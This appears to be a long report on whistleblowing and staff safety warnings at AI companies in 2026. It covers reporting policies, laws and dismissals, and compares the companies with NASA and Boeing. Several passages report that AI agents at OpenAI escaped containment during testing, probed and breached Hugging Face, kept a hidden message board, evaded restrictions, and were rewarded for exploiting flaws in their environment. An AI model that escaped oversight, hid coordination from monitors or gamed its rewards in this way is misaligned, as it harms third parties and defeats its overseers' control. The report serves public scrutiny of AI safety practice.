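A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed their names to a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

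Unlike the emails, the letter did not challenge the signatories' employers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed it. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes approving replies from both companies. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". Employees took little risk by signing a request that company leaders had also signed, which probably helps explain the size of the list. The federal workers who signed open letters against their agencies' leaders in 2025 took a much greater risk.

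The letter also asked for little immediate change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an enthusiastic supporter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparations and not a slowdown now, so people who disagree about the present danger could all support it. But because the letter did not require any executive to postpone anything, it cannot show how its signatories' employers would weigh a warning against an imminent release.

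Competitive pressure helps to explain the rankings. The signatories wrote that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. A leader may fully accept a warning about fast development and still expect that a delay would give the lead to a competitor with the same problem. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at another company, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

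### Concerns that changed a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its newest models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had uncovered earlier undetected cases. The company paused training of its most advanced models. The following Monday it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to DT Next. Training resumed on 1 October.

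This is the company's own admission, and it reflects well on the company. It is also the clearest known case of an AI company giving up a release because its staff objected. The concerns reached people who could act on them, and they decided in the researchers' favour even though the model was finished. By then, however, OpenAI had already shut down the model mainly responsible for the July breach, and state attorneys general were asking it to preserve documents. The researchers in September could point to a breakout that had already happened and had harmed another company, while the employees who sent the emails had only a prediction to offer.

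Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the researchers wrote or how long the argument lasted. The warning is public only because the company had to explain why a product was missing. Other teams may have won smaller arguments that no journalist has heard about.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers agree on little else about the dismissals.

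According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details about what they had shared or with whom.

The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term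 interests.

Both accounts are allegations about motive, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential files while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. A company can also enforce such a rule strictly against people it finds troublesome and overlook the same breach by others. The written policy, the messages to METR and the treatment of other staff who shared similar material would do much to settle the matter. OpenAI has not published this evidence, and it might have good reasons not to, since the messages may contain the information it wanted to protect.

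The published accounts also do not identify a particular warning from the three that leaders had ranked below other priorities. The dispute is about alleged retaliation for how they did their safety work. It belongs beside the emails mainly because it may have affected people still at the company. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about their dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety. Surveys of staff before and after October could test that. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, a colleague who knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs may become more careful about what to tell an outside evaluator.

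### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's law against unfair business practices. The complaint's claims are allegations unless OpenAI has conceded them. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

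The state's most important allegation for the history of staff warnings is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. If OpenAI missed the signs, it needs better monitoring and clearer rules about escalation, which are roughly what it has promised. If it ignored them, somebody understood the danger and went ahead, and that person could have ignored alerts from better monitoring too. The state also claims that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

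The opening pages of the complaint contain little about employees' warnings. They quote current and former OpenAI employees who described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This general statement about the future of AI does not show, as the emails apparently do, that anyone told an executive that a particular test was unsafe.

One reason may be that the state had seen few internal documents. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual phrase in American lawsuits for claims that the accuser believes but does not know first-hand. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question the people who wrote them. The two employees' emails could then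 matter, because an executive who had been told that monitoring was inadequate would find it harder to defend public assurances that it was robust. The case could also settle before any of this becomes public.

The state and OpenAI also differ on how OpenAI found out it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned this only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the two companies worked out the connection the next day. OpenAI knew about Hugging Face's announcement by then, but says it had not yet suspected its models.

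The figure from the complaint that newspapers repeated most, more than 80 losses of control during testing, comes from OpenAI, which gave it to the attorney general. Most of these incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. As with hotline reports, a high count may also reflect a more thorough search.

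OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, which weakens the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless but does not answer the claim that its public assurances were misleading.

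OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called it entirely foreseeable. In the state's view, the attack was what earlier warnings had been about.

The penalties may be too small to change how a company prioritises safety. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000. A different count, such as one violation per misled customer, could produce a far larger sum. The demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct would matter more.

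Florida had alleged that OpenAI disregarded its staff before California made its own allegation. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Altman of "suppressing internal safety warnings" while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. This is a stronger claim than California's "ignored or missed", because suppressing a warning is deliberate. Florida's case is about harm to people who use the chatbot, so it has little bearing on the decisions before the Hugging Face breach.

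### Outside assessors and Anthropic's delay

On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will be able to talk to staff and will receive some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI links the agreements to promises it made under a White House accord.

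Such assessors could give employees another place to take a concern, but the agreements limit how far they can pass it on. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

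The rule makes some sense because it stops one employee's mistake from being published as a finding. It also means that an employee who says "we told them and they went ahead anyway" will need documents, such as the emails that the employees in the New York Times story had, or a colleague's work that Apollo can check, before the public hears about it.

In September, Altman had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of that pledge. It also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer placements to follow.

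Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei said the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Companies rarely admit to choosing safety work over speed unless a public scandal forces them to. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He did not attribute it to a warning from staff either, so leaders may have listened to staff or reached the same view on their own.

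## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI company staff

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring could probably also have used a written procedure. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns and contractors and lists weaknesses in monitoring among the things they should report. Whether or not the two used it, their warning is a good test of what such a policy can do once executives have already decided.

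### A monitoring warning under OpenAI's policy

The policy sorts reports into misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or endangering workplace health and safety. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. As far as has been reported, the two employees described a danger without accusing a colleague of breaking a rule, so their warning would count as an AI Safety Concern.

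| | Misconduct report | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No stated time |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they ask | Did somebody break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, or have they decided, with enough information? |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No stated time, but Compliance says when its review is over |
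| Later check | After 30 to 45 days for complaints such as retaliation | None stated |

OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI Safety Concerns in ordinary meetings about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, staff can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the concern "raises a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made or are making. Under the policy, none of this is a formal investigation.

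According to the New York Times, the executives had read the emails about monitoring and answered by citing the release schedule. Compliance could have found that people with authority had made the decision knowing about the gaps, and closed the matter without anyone asking whether the monitoring was good enough. Most deprioritised warnings would end the same way, because leaders have by definition already received them. The procedure is better suited to the failures of May to July 2026, when the people in charge of the tests had not understood what their colleagues had noticed and their tools had detected. A report to Compliance in June might have corrected that.

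A dissenting employee can still use the policy's wording to ask Compliance who the right decision makers were and which estimates they saw. If nobody formally accepted the risk, or the person who accepted it lacked the authority to do so, the decision does not meet the policy's standard and Compliance has a reason to escalate.

There is a fair argument for keeping safety disagreements out of investigations. A compliance officer cannot tell whether the chance of an incident is 1 per cent or 3, and investigators look for someone to blame, when nobody is at fault in an honest disagreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same difficulty, but its panels report on the substance of a dispute and its staff can appeal. AIWI found no appeal in OpenAI's policy, and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's committee.

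The two tracks also give employees an incentive to blame someone when they raise a warning. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee who accuses a manager of deliberately breaking one should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. A colleague who describes the same danger without blaming anyone has no deadline to rely on. Even the faster track would have been too slow for the release in the worked example, which was eight days away.

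OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Burris found that superiors gave lower ratings to restaurant managers who challenged them, and most of those superiors presumably thought their feedback was honest. AIWI adds that courts may not enforce OpenAI's promise beyond what the law already requires, because American employment contracts usually let companies dismiss people at will.

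### Other developers and their grades

OpenAI's policy is nonetheless the most complete that a leading developer had published by January 2026. It grew from three pages to 13, and AIWI judged that it at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy.

Anthropic had released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, and had promised to publish more. The released policy says Anthropic considers such internal reports legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell what legal basis this had or how the document fitted with the company's other internal policies. The policy helps employees who can point to a broken commitment. An employee worried about a danger the framework does not mention would need another channel, and outsiders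 could not see what that channel offered.

Google DeepMind staff rely on the parent company's code of conduct, which lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why, though it described its investigation procedures and timeframes when the institute surveyed it. In *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the institute also asks whether a company's policy covers credible safety concerns about conduct that breaks no specific rule. That is the most important question for a deprioritised warning, and a published policy would let employees check the answer.

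In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories began asking AI companies to publish their policies. One company, which The Information did not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter. The campaign also asked for reports on how the channels perform, as described in *Call on AI Companies*. These reports would be more useful than the policies because they could include how many safety concerns a company received in a year and how many changed a decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records allow at least rough estimates of such figures.

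Several outside groups score the companies:

- The Future of Life Institute marks whether a company has made clear that its secrecy agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba 0, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.
- The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) looks at conduct. It noted repeated conflicts at Google between managers and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, and no known retaliation at OpenAI in the months before November 2025.
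- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The results from Stelling and colleagues matter to anyone trying to escalate a warning outside their own management chain, although the study was not designed to grade whistleblowing. At most of these companies, an employee could not tell from the framework which senior person outside the product team is responsible for risk. The graders assessed only the documents, so a company may have such a person without mentioning it.

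### Promises never to criticise

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms apparently dated from 2017, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. They stayed secret for so long because most people who knew about them had agreed not to disclose them. Daniel Kokotajlo could describe them because he had refused to sign.

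Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions on shares, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on them. OpenAI dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic had used similar terms in severance agreements. In July, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

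On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks when other processes have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had the Integrity Line and a new board committee on safety. Google did not comment.

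OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October, so the companies met some of the requests, at least on paper. But these changes were voluntary, and no law stopped another developer from writing the same clause. In October 2026 a research engineer in London, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over its parent company's military work and was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". Other British staff checked their contracts and found the same clause. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that it removed the ban on criticism after employment for new hires but not from existing contracts.

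Google had scored 7 out of 10 on this subject about nine months earlier. The clause may also be unenforceable in some cases, since British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. One employee suspected that it was meant to intimidate people. It could do that without ever reaching a court, because an employee who is unsure whether it is valid would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

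### Whether the law covers a danger that breaks no rule

The 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated (CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes the passage). Launching on time despite a warning is usually legal, so an employee who objects may be reporting nothing unlawful. The main laws differ on whether that matters:

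| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York | Employees | Yes |
| Most other US states | Varies | No |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Yes, if health or safety is in danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and others | No, it requires a possible breach of EU law |
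| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, among others | No, it concerns fraud and securities rules |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No, it concerns securities law |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, offers the protection most specific to AI, but its threshold is high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted exactly what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have met that threshold unless they could also argue that a worse escape might follow.

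The law also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out many of the people who might notice a danger. The monitoring engineer in the worked example would probably qualify, but a salesperson who heard about the gap from a customer might not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy lets anyone use the anonymous channel, which is broader access than the law seems to require.

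For warnings that do qualify, SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. AIWI did not find the monthly or quarterly duty in OpenAI's policy, though the company may carry them out anyway. The quarterly report could matter a good deal to someone whose chief executive has already said no, because it puts the warning in front of the board, but it could easily arrive after the launch.

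SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports a broken commitment is therefore reporting a violation of law. This helps only if the commitment is definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company can put a launch first without violating its framework. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delay. In the worked example, a 10-day delay would have cost $20 million, 20 times the maximum fine for one violation.

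The EU directive covers only breaches of EU law, but ignoring a danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the directive protects people who report violations of the act. Staff can also send anonymous reports directly to the EU's AI Office. Going to the press is riskier. According to the EU appendix in OpenAI's policy, the law may protect staff who do so if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Staff whose warnings were acknowledged but not acted on have an argument under the first condition.

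US government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but federal law has no general equivalent for private companies. Their employees generally have to connect a warning to a particular kind of wrongdoing. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley may help if the disclosure also involves securities or shareholder fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Andrew Harris's warning about Microsoft's login flaw would have been hard to present as a report of such fraud.

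The Supreme Court narrowed federal protection further in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not reported them to the SEC, and the court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who first reports to a manager, as most companies ask, therefore has no protection under that act until they also report to the SEC. Few safety warnings involve securities law, but the ruling affects the advice lawyers give. AIWI cites the National Whistleblower Center's general advice to avoid internal channels, especially when the company's lawyers run them.

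Even an employee the law covers has to show why the employer acted. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

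### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations or security failures that could let somebody, including a foreign power, steal AI technology. Violations include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

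That last part comes close to describing a deprioritised warning. The employee would need to show only that they reasonably believed the danger was real, not that it was real or that the company broke another law. The word "appropriately" is difficult because a company could argue that it considered the danger, judged the delay too costly and so responded appropriately. A court might then have to decide whether a reasonable employee could disagree, which is a much easier test for the employee than proving that the launch was wrong.

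The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports made inside the company as well as to the government, closing the gap that *Digital Realty* left for AI staff. Employees could take a retaliation case to court even if their contract required private arbitration, and could receive double back pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that employees need only report in good faith to be protected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose amending which dangers and people it covers, its penalties and remedies, and where staff can report.

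The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unresolved in mid-November, and Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*).

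Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. Grassley will be in the minority, but a bill with Democratic sponsors could still pass.

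Congress could also weaken state protections. In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other groups warned that overriding state AI laws would take critical protections away from whistleblowers. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* says that a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, although Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. The draft would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Without that requirement, a California employee could no longer report a company's violation of its safety plan as a breach of state law, even if the rest of SB 53's whistleblower section remained.

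### The case for secrecy

AI companies have a serious reason to restrict what staff tell outsiders. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology has implications for US national security. A leaked document might help a competitor or a foreign government copy a model, or it might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. If the two employees had published details of OpenAI's monitoring gaps, anyone wanting to misuse its systems could have read them.

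A confidential report to a government body avoids most of this harm, and OpenAI's policy allows staff to make one without telling the company first. Disclosure to an outside evaluator is a harder case. The outside authorities listed in the policy are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement and legislators, so they don't include a non-profit like METR. The policy also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators therefore depends on the company's view of what it has authorised, which is close to the centre of the dispute over the October dismissals. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that those dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. He runs AIWI, so he has direct experience of such cases and a stake in the argument.

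The secrecy argument is also stronger for some parts of a warning than for others. How a monitor works may be sensitive, but an attacker gains very little from knowing that executives kept a release date after staff told them the monitoring was inadequate. Employees can often tell a legislator what was decided, and by whom, without including the technical detail.

The need for secrecy does not justify a lifetime ban on criticism. A confidentiality agreement already covers technical secrets, so adding a promise not to criticise mainly protects the company's reputation. Kokotajlo refused to make that promise when he left OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

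## Where the comparison with AI companies holds and where it fails

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. He then argued in The Atlantic that the leading AI companies should run like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, had earlier likened the unheeded emails about monitoring to the Ford Pinto scandal. Such comparisons are useful only if an AI company resembles a reactor operator or a carmaker closely enough for the same remedies to work. The resemblance is close enough for schedule pressure, but mostly not for the worst harms that people predict from AI.

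### Schedules

Executives told two employees that testing had to keep pace with the release date, an instruction that could also have been given about a shuttle launch. AI companies also launch more often than NASA did. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year, or one every 15 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in October and November 2026, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

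On the other hand, a company can release a model to a few customers first, restrict it or withdraw it, while nobody can call back a shuttle after launch. Missing a release date can also be fairly painless. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business.

That flexibility helps less with testing, which the two employees had written about. Thiokol could compress an O-ring at 50 °F repeatedly without hurting anybody. At OpenAI the accident happened during the test, so an executive who rushed the testing was rushing work that was itself dangerous.

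### Anomalies and missed signals

Three times between late May and early July 2026, people at OpenAI noticed signs that agents were getting round their restrictions, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. O-ring erosion became routine in much the same way. OpenAI's training may have strengthened the agents' habit of getting round restrictions, since Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that some models received positive rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Asianet Newsable adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Staff can hardly treat each of so many incidents as an emergency.

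Vaughan's normalisation of deviance took years, though, and happened through formal reviews in which engineers wrote down why erosion was acceptable. OpenAI had six weeks, and nobody seems to have reviewed the signs together. Its responders fixed the flaws they found in July, while Marshall kept flying the same joint. Two days after the last of those fixes, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The closer parallel is the foam loss, which NASA put in the wrong category. OpenAI's responders similarly treated the episode as a flaw in one piece of software, when the lasting problem was that agents kept looking for flaws.

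Lingenfelter (2026), in *Challenger*, asks how an organisation can know what its parts already know. OpenAI had the same difficulty. In early July, its incident response leaders still did not know about the agents' message board that colleagues had seen in May, just as Aldrich did not know about Thiokol's objections. The comparison fails for the emails about monitoring, which did reach executives.

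Some warning signs at AI companies go unnoticed, and a dissent procedure is useless until someone notices them. Thiokol's engineers could take apart each recovered booster and look at the grease, but no staff can read everything that thousands of agents do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found long after the breach that OpenAI's agents had sent odd files to Hugging Face's servers on 13 May, apparently to look for a way in.

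### Disputes over retaliation

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical manager who worked on AI safety, in 2024. He had told the company's leaders that they were doing too little to keep out foreign attackers, and he says this was why he was dismissed. An OpenAI spokesperson said his concerns had not led to his departure, according to *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. In Lochridge's dispute with OceanGate, the employer also gave a different reason, and outsiders could not see the files.

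Confidentiality makes these disputes harder to judge at an AI company. Nearly everything a safety researcher handles is secret, so an employer that wants a reason other than the warnings for dismissing a researcher can probably find a breach of the information rules. Employers in other industries, such as OceanGate, have also accused dissenters of breaching confidentiality, but a submersible company has fewer secrets than an AI company.

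### Leaders who agree about the danger

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Thiokol's managers never made a comparable statement about the O-rings.

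Hubinger's figure works out to roughly 1 per cent a year. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to show that a large core meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years, so Hubinger's estimate is about a hundred times higher. The comparison is loose, because his figure is a personal guess about a whole industry and the commission's applies to a single reactor. But his estimate could be much too high and still exceed the commission's threshold.

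Thiokol and Marshall argued about how likely an accident was, but when both sides agree about the danger, the argument is about whether waiting would reduce it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies, almost any delay is justified, so a leader who accepts those numbers and still refuses to wait must think that waiting would remove almost none of the risk. Coxon made a claim of this kind, saying that researchers carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Amodei thinks waiting could help a lot if others slowed down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

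AI companies differ less from the older cases once a warning becomes specific. Rice agreed that al-Qaeda was dangerous and still put a regional review first. An executive who fears extinction in the 2030s may not connect that fear to a monitoring gap this month. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is an ordinary disagreement about how likely the danger is, and testing could narrow it. A dissenter at an AI company should therefore name the decision that ought to change, since repeating that AI is dangerous achieves little.

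### Why stopping alone is harder than at Boeing

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI race with the pressure on Boeing to catch up with Airbus. It also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety measures. It concludes that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals sometimes do.

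Boeing and the AI companies face similar financial pressures. But a late 737 MAX would only have sent some passengers to Airbus, whose planes were no more dangerous. AI leaders, by contrast, can argue that if a careful company slows down, a careless one will take the lead and everybody will be less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports comparisons by two OpenAI researchers that fit this argument better than Boeing does. Leo Gao wrote of a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao pointed to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate catastrophic risks.

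The argument rules out more delay when the rival is more careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has an 80 per cent chance of being first to build some very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it gets there first and 10 per cent if its rival does, so the total risk is 6 per cent. A safety fix would cut the company's own 5 per cent to 4, but each week spent on it adds 2 percentage points to the rival's chance of winning. A two-week fix lowers the total risk to about 5.4 per cent, but a fix that takes seven weeks or more raises it. If the rival is equally careful, at 5 per cent, the fix is worth any delay that leaves the company some chance of winning. Each company has a motive to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, though this can't be true of all of them.

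Most staff who raise warnings ask for a short delay. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement very substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. Halting one hacking test for two weeks would set a company back far less. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, and GPT-6 Astra still came out within weeks. Competition is therefore a serious reason not to slow down a whole company, but a weak reason to leave a gap in monitoring open.

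### A danger without a cold seal to test

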